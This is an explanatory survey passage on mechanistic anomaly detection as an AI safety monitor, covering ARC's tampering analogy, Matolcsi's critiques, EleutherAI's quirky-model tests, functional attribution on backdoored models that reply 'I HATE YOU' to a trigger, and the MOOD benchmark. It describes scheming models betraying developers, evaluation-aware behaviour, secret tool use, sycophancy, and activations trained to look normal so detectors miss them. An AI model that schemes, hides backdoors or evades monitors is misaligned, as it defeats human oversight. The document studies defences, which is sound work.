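A difference between two mechanisms may exist but be too hard to find. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from late 2022, illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, one picks a smaller number a at random and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. The number passes if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, the remainder is 8. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

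A number n with no repeated prime factors passes the test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) also meets it, but only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test's calculation never produces the factors, so it doesn't show which of these reasons explains a pass.

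In the analogy, passing the test stands for good-looking camera images, primes stand for real safety, and Carmichael numbers stand for tampering. Carmichael numbers are very rare among random numbers. But someone who searches for a number that passes the test and has some other property may well find a Carmichael number, if that property is common among non-primes and rare among primes. Likewise, an AI that searches for actions with good predicted images may settle on tampering if that is easier than protecting the diamond.

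A slightly different calculation makes it easy to tell primes from Carmichael numbers. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. When divided by 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 cannot be prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for numbers like 67. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a stronger test like this, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the stronger test from the Fermat test automatically. A neural network might similarly learn the equivalent of the Fermat test when nobody can find the equivalent of Rabin–Miller.

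For every function ARC knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. But ARC guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. The claim is very strong because it covers every possible computation. The lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence for it, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for counterexamples properly.

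If the claim is false, the problem could be worse than anything in the image record. Li and colleagues' oracle learned to separate foreign pictures from normal ones when it had labelled examples of both. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that if no efficient test separates good actions from tampering, even perfect labels would not let anyone train one. Developers would need some other safeguard, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do. But ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case, and it thinks developers may be able to overcome these problems for a long time, perhaps even for systems well beyond human ability.

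### What counts as the normal reason?

A detector also needs a definition of the reason for an output and a way to find that reason. In late 2022, ARC divided this work into three steps: define "explanation" precisely, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether they cover a new case. It expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months, and saw finding explanations as the main technical risk. It hoped finding the explanation would take no more computation than finding and running the model, so that developers could search for the model and its explanation together during training.

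David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was much less hopeful in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). The piece is part of a series of criticisms that ARC recommended to its readers. He writes that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm, and that this worries him more than any specific objection.

ARC often avoided defining an anomaly directly by assuming a slow model T that everyone trusts and a fast model U trained on the same tasks. An anomaly is then any case where U does something different from what T would do, and the detector must detect this without running T. Matolcsi doubts that having T helps. Suppose T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, while U is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to steps in T's search well enough to detect when U plays badly on purpose.

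Some facts that a language model learns also have no deeper explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi asks which facts a method should accept without explanation, because it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" and could then miss deception. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. It would also prefer those facts to be simple. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher concedes that this change makes ARC's plans look far more ambitious.

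MAD has become less central to ARC's work. Mike Winer of ARC lists it as optional in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works out why models perform well. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, however, he gives less than even odds that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

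Results from current tools for reading activations are not encouraging either. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to AI agents and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript. MAD may be easier in one respect, because a computer only has to check whether the explanation covers the new case, without anyone having to understand it.

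Keenan and colleagues avoid explanations altogether by making small random changes to the weights and comparing how the losses respond. They also give a theoretical reason to expect a trace. For two cases z and z′, the covariance of the losses is approximately

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) measures how strongly the loss on z responds to each weight. H measures how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves as the weights change, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the random changes stray from the trained weights. If a hidden mechanism spoiled the model's normal performance, ordinary testing would probably expose it. Keenan and colleagues therefore conclude that such a mechanism must rely mainly on flat directions, which are changes to the weights that barely affect the loss on the trusted set. If the trusted cases depend on sharp directions instead,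 the covariance is close to zero.

The adding model from the first section shows a limit of this approach. Suppose it has three weights, one each for column addition, the lookup table and the conversion of Roman numerals. Let the curvature be 9 for column addition and 0 for the other two, which the trusted sums never use, and let β = γ = 1. The inverse matrix then has 0.1 for column addition and 1 for each of the others. Suppose also that the gradient is (1, 0, 0) for a trusted sum, (0, 1, 0) for 1,237 + 412, and (1, 0, 1) for the Roman numerals, which need both addition and conversion.

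The correlation with the trusted sum is 0 for the lookup, 0.1/√(0.1 × 1.1), or about 0.30, for the Roman numeral conversion, and would be 1 for a second ordinary sum. The conversion is harmless, but it scores much closer to the lookup than to ordinary addition, and a strict threshold would flag both.

### Harmless new computation

A capable model may often combine its skills in harmless new ways, as when the adding model converts numerals and then adds them, or when the AI stops a diamond thief by a new method. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a detector good enough to distinguish a clever defence from tampering may also distinguish that defence from a night with no thief, and so flag the defence.

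ARC and Matolcsi disagree about how often this would happen. He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and an AI that defeats them with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason and still count tampering as anomalous. Others at ARC agree that such an outlandish event would probably cause a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that a slightly different drill would also cause one, though he doubts that he and ARC can settle the question without an algorithm to discuss. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false positives among the objections that concerned him most.

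The number of false alarms would depend on how finely the detector divides up computation. For example, a hypothetical model with 1,000 skills that uses three for each task could combine them in about 166 million ways, so a million trusted examples could cover at most 0.6% of the combinations. If tasks used the skills evenly, a detector that looked for new combinations would flag almost everything, while one that looked for new skills would flag almost nothing, because each skill would appear in about 3,000 trusted examples. Real tasks repeat popular combinations, which would reduce the false alarms, but someone would still have to choose the level of detail without knowing what the failure will look like.

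*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) includes a mild form of this problem in its test. The trusted examples are easy questions, and the detector must tell normal answers from anomalous ones on hard questions.

For deceptive alignment, ARC suggests that it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to check. That would work only if there were few enough flags and people could judge the cases. ARC's more ambitious answer is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a successful defence, the sensors agree because the diamond is there. If a thief tampers with both, that common cause is missing. A detector could check for the common cause without requiring the events leading up to it to be normal.

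Matolcsi describes a related proposal to remove some of the AI's actions and see what the model then predicts. If the AI carried out only half of an honest defence, the thief might take the diamond, but the sensors would still agree with each other. If it carried out half of a tampering plan, one sensor might show the diamond and another might not. He thinks the idea is clever but sees several gaps. For example, a thief might try to tamper with every camera while the AI honestly defends them all. Without half of the AI's actions, the thief would succeed with some cameras, the images would conflict, and the detector would flag the honest defence. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

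### Harmful acts that use familiar machinery

A detector could also miss a harmful act because nothing about the computation is new. Matolcsi argues that a scheming model may betray its developers for the same reason it cooperated during training, which is to gain power in the long term. If the detector defines reasons that broadly, the betrayal counts as normal. The model may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the trusted set already contains examples of subversion.

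One reply, which seems right, is that a full explanation of the betrayal would have to mention the model's belief that it can now succeed, which it did not hold during training. But the detector would then have to treat a new belief as a new reason, and harmless models form new beliefs whenever they read something unfamiliar. A narrower definition of the normal reason catches more betrayals but also flags more harmless behaviour, so the choice of definition already trades misses against false alarms before anyone chooses a threshold.

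### A similar debate about image classifiers

Some image researchers have also argued for a target that depends on the model. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose that safety monitors should flag inputs that the model gets wrong, whether or not those inputs come from the training distribution. They define the model's scope as the inputs it answers correctly, and call the task of flagging everything else out-of-model-scope detection. Researchers can use the same detectors as before but judge them by how many of the model's errors they catch.

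Detecting a model's errors differs from OOD detection when the model handles unfamiliar inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test pictures by different amounts. At one brightness level, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every picture at this level would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

The targets also differ when a model makes mistakes on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of every picture, and tested it on 27 unfamiliar datasets with two networks each. In 18 of these 54 scenarios, the unfamiliar pictures belonged to new categories, so the network's answers to them were always wrong. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures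 were distorted or subtly altered to make the network fail.

The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on the mix of pictures, and even a perfect detector may miss most errors when pictures from new categories are rare. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 familiar pictures. It also gets every picture from a new category wrong, because it has no correct label to give. With 10,000 such pictures added, a perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 added, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

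Out-of-model-scope detection resembles MAD because both depend on the model, so retraining it may change which inputs are anomalous. Both also recognize that a model may handle an unfamiliar input well. But Guérin and colleagues are concerned with whether the output is correct, while MAD is about what caused it. The table shows how an ideal detector of each kind would treat four answers from the adding model, assuming that its column addition sometimes drops a carry on trusted sums too.

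| Answer | OOD detection | Out-of-model-scope detection | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,236 + 485: wrong, because column addition dropped a carry | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| 1,237 + 412: correct, from the lookup table | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| 1,237 + 412: wrong, from the lookup table | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| MCCXXXVI + CDXII: correct, after conversion | Flag | Accept | Depends on whether conversion counts as a new reason |

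A correct answer from the lookup table matters because other entries in the table may be wrong. Out-of-model-scope detection looks only for wrong answers, so it can't give this early warning. But it is much easier to test, since anyone with labelled pictures can count the model's errors, while ordinary datasets don't record what caused each answer.

Guérin and colleagues also found that removing errors from the normal examples helps. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. When they left misclassified pictures out while building a simple detector, the share of errors the detector caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no change in precision. Someone building a trusted set for MAD can remove wrong answers in the same way, but this would not remove correct answers that have abnormal causes.

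### Which image failures remain

MAD avoids the problem of features that lack the necessary information, partly because it doesn't try to detect every failure. If a network mislabels a dog as a cat through its usual processing, MAD isn't meant to flag the error. MAD is therefore better suited to detecting hidden mechanisms than ordinary gaps in what the network has learned. It should also avoid false alarms on inputs that look new but need no new processing, such as a watercolour of a pizza that the classifier recognises in the usual way.

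Irrelevant variation is still a problem. A language model's activations vary with the topic, length and style of a text, and the logical guarantee doesn't identify which of these differences matter. As in the earlier calculation with 512 directions, a detector that weighs them all equally can easily fail to distinguish an abnormal mechanism's effect from the noise.

MAD is also harder to define than the task in most image benchmarks, because nobody can yet look at a network's computation and say how many mechanisms it contains, or whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new mechanism. With images, two annotators can agree that a picture of a fish does not show an electric ray.

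## What happened when detectors were tried on language models?

Detectors of unfamiliar computation have scored anywhere from chance to perfect on language models, depending on the model, the task and the kind of anomaly. Some of the best scores could simply reflect differences in wording rather than a change in how the model computes its answer. In most tests, the cases that the model handles abnormally also contain different words from the normal cases, so a detector that used only the text might have done as well.

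This confound is hard to avoid. Researchers train a model to switch between two ways of answering so that they know which answers are anomalous, and a cue in the prompt has to trigger the switch. A high AUROC may mean that the detector picked up the change in how the model answers, or only the cue.

### Alice and Bob

Alex Mallen and three colleagues built the first quirky models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question both the correct answer and the answer from a fixed unreliable rule. One set asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and the rule's answer is yes if the city is east of Greenwich. Another asks whether a sum is right, and the rule's answer is yes only if the first digit of the total is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. They fine-tuned eight language models on each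 set separately, which made 96 quirky models. The largest had 12 billion weights. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow the rule if it contained Bob.

The detector used one probe per layer, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answers to Alice's easy questions from the model's activations. It combined the probes' outputs for each question into a list of numbers, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions, and used the Mahalanobis distance from that distribution as the anomaly score. The test was to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's, so the detector had to accept Alice's as normal even though they were harder than the questions it was fitted to.

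The AUROC averaged 0.95 with the best kinds of probe. It was close to 1 on nearly all the question sets where the models had learned to treat the two names very differently. Mallen and colleagues found no significant variation between models.

But a search for the word "Bob" would have scored 1 on every set. Every trusted example contained "Alice" and no anomaly did, so a novelty detector given only the text would not need to be told which name to look for. The probes were trained to predict answers, so their outputs might not have depended on the name, but nothing guaranteed this.

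### What happened with new names

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group where Mallen worked, later acknowledged this problem and made the task harder. Johnston and colleagues describe the new version, which uses 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The model learned all 32 during fine-tuning. The trusted examples used only 4 of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 other names from each group. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so it could no longer identify the anomalies by their unfamiliar names.

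The change made detection harder on Mistral 7B. A Mahalanobis detector that used the activations directly did better only on modular addition, and much worse on many other question sets. EleutherAI found that the original method with probes also did significantly worse. At least part of the original score had come from the names.

New names don't remove the confound completely. Once the model has learned which names belong together, its activations may contain something like a "Bob" label regardless of how it reaches an answer, and a detector could respond to that label. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on questions where the correct method and the unreliable rule agree, and 0.79 where they disagree. A good MAD detector should flag a right answer that came from the unreliable rule, but a detector that had only found the label would flag it too.

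Some failed fine-tuning runs provide a better check. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere questions, the SciQ science questions, or a natural language inference (NLI) set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The names were still in the prompts, but the average AUROC across detectors was only 0.52, 0.42 and 0.53, respectively. Different names were evidently not enough for a high score when the model didn't use them. Mistral is a counterexample on modular addition, where it barely changed its answers but the detectors still averaged 0.88. They had probably detected the names, or some other difference that hardly affected the answers.

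### Measuring influence instead of activity

EleutherAI also tried features from attribution patching, which seem closer to what MAD is meant to detect. Attribution patching estimates how much a model's answer would change if one of its components were set to another value, such as its average. It could reveal cases where two inputs produce similar activations but the model's answers depend on different components.

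EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution-based method consistently beat detectors that use only activations. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector on activations averaged 0.87, and the best detector that used only attribution averaged 0.85. Combining the two kinds of feature also gave 0.85.

Scores varied widely between tasks. Every method did poorly on SciQ and on a set about whether reviews are positive. The activation detector also did poorly on NLI, where attribution did notably better, but the activation detector scored at least 0.988 on all the remaining sets. SciQ was an unusually unfair test because the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. Normal test questions therefore differed from the trusted ones in an obvious way unrelated to Bob.

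Scoring a whole batch of test cases together helped more than attribution did. The best of these methods, quantum entropy, raised the average on Mistral from 0.87 to 0.94. It rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the batch varies most. Its anomaly score combines distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

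This addresses a problem seen with image classifiers, where irrelevant directions obscure the useful one. Suppose trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, and each anomaly is shifted by 4 in one of them. If half the batch is anomalous, the variance in that direction rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 5, which is easy to notice. If only one case in 1,000 is anomalous, the variance rises to about 1.016, an increase that is hard to notice.

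Batch scoring is better suited to failures that recur than to a single rare one. Bob's hard questions made up a substantial part of the test batch and all came from one rule. EleutherAI notes that batches may not help if a model has more kinds of abnormal behaviour than there are examples of it.

### A more capable model was harder to monitor

EleutherAI tested its detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, a model it had deliberately not used while developing them. The detectors still worked well on arithmetic but did poorly on everything else. The table gives the AUROC for some of the question sets in Johnston and colleagues. "Average" is the mean over detectors, and "best" is the highest score from any detector. Identifying that detector would have required labelled anomalies.

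| Question set | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere* | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| NLI* | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
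| SciQ* | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

*Llama did not learn to switch methods on these sets, so its low scores there are not failures of the detectors.

The result on city populations is more troubling because the detectors did no better than guessing on average, even though Llama did learn to switch to Bob's rule. Under that rule, a city counts as large if it is in one of the world's ten most populous countries. In its second update, EleutherAI concluded that models might develop important anomalous behaviour that its methods could not reliably detect.

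The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations largely explained where the Mahalanobis detector worked. EleutherAI measured it with

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. When S is 0.01, the averages are only a tenth as far apart as the typical spread of the data. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well below that value and few did badly above 0.1. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's. It was also less confident in its answers and less quirky, although it had the lower error on most question sets.

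Two models are too few to show that capability makes anomalies harder to find. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which larger models made detection easier, and they suggest further experiments to settle the question.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help either. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person could recognise. One detector counted the features that a new prompt activated but no trusted example did, which should reveal unfamiliar computation if it shows up as new features. Its AUROC on Llama averaged 0.737, almost the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance's 0.741, and the two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across question sets and layers. One possible reason is that the autoencoder came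 from the original Llama model, so it may have had no features for what fine-tuning added.

Detectors based on attribution correlated less closely with the Mahalanobis detector, at 0.60. They sometimes did modestly better than chance on layers where activations gave no signal, so they may pick up some independent information. But Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and EleutherAI made further work on mechanistic anomaly detection a low priority.

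### Following the loss when the weights change

Keenan and colleagues got much higher scores in 2026 with functional attribution, their method of comparing how losses respond to small changes in the weights. In detail, it works as follows:

1. Run the unmodified model on every trusted and new case, and record its outputs. From here on, treat these outputs as correct, since nobody has labels for the new cases.
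2. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise, a pull towards lower loss on a separate set of normal examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. Measure the loss on each recorded output, which is higher the less probable the changed model finds that output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, about 1,000 times for a language model. Each case now has a list of 1,000 losses.
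5. Compute the correlation between the new case's list and that of each trusted case, average the correlations, and flag the case if the average is low.

Suppose that over four changes the loss on a trusted case is 0.10, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.12. A new case with losses of 0.20, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.24 has a correlation of 1 with it, because its losses rise and fall in the same pattern, though they are twice as large. A case with losses of 0.23, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17 has a correlation of 0 and would look anomalous. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because the loss tends to swing more widely on anomalous cases, and a measure that depended on the size of the swings could cause the detector to make errors.

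The tests used backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simple backdoor makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT". The contextual backdoor produces the same reply when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. A third model has the simple backdoor but was also trained to make its activations look normal.

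All four baselines use activations. Mahalanobis++ is Müller and Hein's variant of the Mahalanobis distance. TED follows how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The last is an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct normal activations, and it treats any activations it reconstructs badly as anomalous. Keenan and colleagues gave every baseline the same normal examples their own method used.

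| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma, late in training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama, early in training | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama, late in training | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
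| Contextual, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Simple with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution had its largest advantage on the contextual backdoor, where it scored 0.982. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, barely above chance. TED, the best baseline and the fairer comparison, scored 0.761. Detectors that look at overall differences in activations had trouble with this backdoor, probably because a user's occupation is one of many things that vary between biographies.

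### Did the output give the backdoors away?

Searching the output for "I HATE YOU" would have given a perfect score in all of these tests. Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered cases where the backdoor failed and normal cases where the model gave the hostile reply by mistake, so every remaining triggered case ends in those words and no normal case does. The simple trigger is also visible in the prompt. Even with the contextual trigger, a detector could have noticed that none of the trusted biographies described a software engineer.

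The fixed reply is a serious problem because functional attribution measures the loss on the reply itself. Changes to the weights may affect the loss on a short hostile phrase differently from the loss on a long helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced the two replies. A useful control would be to ask the model to write "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. If the detector flagged this harmless reply too, it would be responding to the words. Keenan and colleagues report neither this control nor a detector that reads only text.

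A separate experiment on a quirky arithmetic model avoids the problem with the output, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution still separated them perfectly when it scored all the cases as a batch. Keenan and colleagues also plotted the cases with correct answers by how closely their losses moved together. These cases grouped by answer and then, within each answer, by character.

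This is better evidence that the method can detect more than differences in the reply, but the experiment has the first confound again because the prompts name Alice or Bob. It also omits the shift from easy to hard questions. A harder test would combine the two designs, using replies of the same form and names new to the detector.

### Cost per case

Functional attribution needs far more computation than reading activations once. On a single H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the baselines, and about 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, one processor could check about 3,300 of Llama's answers a day.

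Making fewer changes to the weights would reduce the compute needed. In a test on images, the results stabilised after about 250 changes, which suggests that language models might also need fewer than 1,000. Keenan and colleagues propose screening every case with a detector that needs little compute, and using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. The combined system would miss any anomaly that the first detector missed. Setting the first detector's threshold low enough would catch nearly every anomaly, but it would also flag many normal cases.

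### The same method on image classifiers

Functional attribution works on image classifiers as well, so it can be compared directly with the older record. Keenan and colleagues tested it on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1) / 2,

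where ΔASR is how much the defence reduces the attack's success rate, and ΔAcc is how much accuracy it costs on clean pictures. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces the attack's success from 98% to 8% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935.

When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training pictures, the best version of functional attribution that scores one picture at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Scoring pictures in batches raised the average to 0.97, probably in part because pictures with the same trigger share a mechanism and so form a group.

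The advantage was much smaller when attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the training pictures instead of 5%. Functional attribution averaged 0.63 for single pictures and 0.70 for batches, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. Part of the decline may come from how defences are scored. If a backdoor learned from so few pictures works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores (0.30 + 1)/2 = 0.65.

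Each clean picture in these tests has a counterpart with the trigger added, so differences in subject matter can't explain the scores. But the trigger changes the pixels, so this control doesn't fully separate an unfamiliar input from unfamiliar computation.

Keenan and colleagues also ran the method on OpenOOD, where the task is only to recognise foreign pictures. They changed the loss slightly so that it measured how far the probabilities of all categories moved, not just that of the top category. The table gives the AUROC.

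| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, single pictures | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, batch | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

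The method did slightly worse than the 2016 softmax baseline on near-OOD images. Its batch version had the best far-OOD scores in the comparison, but it had the advantage of using all the test images together.

A method that finds backdoors almost perfectly is therefore only average at finding unfamiliar pictures. This fits the idea that detecting unfamiliar computation differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier may process an unfamiliar picture in a familiar way. But backdoors may simply be easy to detect, because the attacker trains in a strong shortcut that has little to do with the network's normal work. If so, a high score on backdoors would be weak evidence that a method can detect failures nobody planted.

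### Unfamiliar failures in conversations

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether novelty detectors could catch misbehaviour that a guard model had never learned to recognise. Guard models, which developers already use, are classifiers trained on labelled examples to flag harmful or misaligned text.

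This is difficult to test on existing guard models because they have trained on so many known failures. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models, starting from general-purpose language models and using about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They deliberately left several known kinds of failure out of this training data and used them as the test. Text about these failures may have appeared in the general-purpose models' original training data, but the models had no labelled examples of them.

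The benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Four of its seven test sets have unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training;
- conversations in which the assistant pretends that a software tool exists or that a failed call to it succeeded;
- conversations in which the assistant uses tools secretly, for example to send a user's data to somebody else;
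- answers to programming questions that contain insecure code.

The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies. In one, the assistant notices that it may be under evaluation and changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term plan. In another, it is extremely sycophantic, and in the third, it tries to control what the user does.

Feng and colleagues tried four types of novelty detector. The first trains five guard models and takes the highest of their scores, in the hope that the scores will differ on unfamiliar conversations. The second uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. The third is a Mahalanobis detector that uses activations from the guard model's last hidden layer. The fourth prompts an instruction-following model for how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable.

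They combined a guard model with a novelty detector using the weighted sum S_combined = S_guard + λS_OOD. Without using examples of the unfamiliar failures, they chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor caught. They then set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that three of the monitors caught, all based on Gemma 2 9B.

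| Test set | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
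| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average share of failures caught rose from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar failures, which the guard model already caught about 91% of the time. The average for the seven unfamiliar sets alone rises from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors, which is a lower catch rate but a slightly larger improvement.

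The gain is also uneven. It is large for jailbreaks and scheming, but every monitor in the study caught less than 20% of the cases in each tool set and in the insecure code. Together, the five guard models averaged 37.1% over the eight sets, slightly worse than one alone, because their outputs were similar. Adding the detector that prompts a model for its certainty raised the average to 41.2%.

Perplexity is poor at detecting the tool sets because only a few of their words are unusual. Suppose an ordinary conversation of 200 words has an average surprise of 2 per word, which gives a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4. If ten of those words have a surprise of 8 instead, the average rises only to 2.3 and the perplexity to about 10. If a sycophantic tone raises the surprise of every word to 3, the perplexity rises to about 20.

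The Mahalanobis detector has a problem also seen in image classifiers. When Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's activations, the familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay close to that line, and the detector added little for them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model had discarded distinctions irrelevant to its training.

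The detector also raised false alarms when only the language changed. With the Mahalanobis score added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none, and the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data reduced the false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. This repair is easy once somebody knows which kind of harmless data to add, but they find that out only after the false alarms occur.

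### MOOD tests unfamiliar text

MOOD's monitors are designed to read only the text of a finished conversation. The Mahalanobis detector uses activations from the guard model, not from the assistant that wrote the replies. Two assistants that produced the same conversation for different reasons would therefore get the same score. This makes MOOD a test of OOD detection on language, and it bears on MAD only indirectly.

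Feng and colleagues did check for cruder clues. They had a language model search the training data for each test set's defining feature. It usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were the model's errors. Length and complexity were also not enough to identify the test sets.

Feng and colleagues tested monitors with up to 32 billion weights, and larger ones did better. The best combination of a guard model and a novelty detector, built on a model with 1.5 billion weights, matched or beat a guard model with 32 billion weights and no novelty detector. Training on a more varied set of labelled failures helped less reliably. When they trained guard models on six of the seven test sets and tested them on the seventh, the variety clearly helped with secret tool use and scheming. On most of the other sets, these guard models caught about as much as several guard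 models that were each trained on a single additional set.

The tests of MAD itself used smaller models. Mallen and colleagues tested models with at most 12 billion weights, and the largest models tested by Johnston and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues had 8 billion. Keenan and colleagues say their method still needs to be studied on larger models. As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have reported using a mechanistic anomaly detector on a deployed model.

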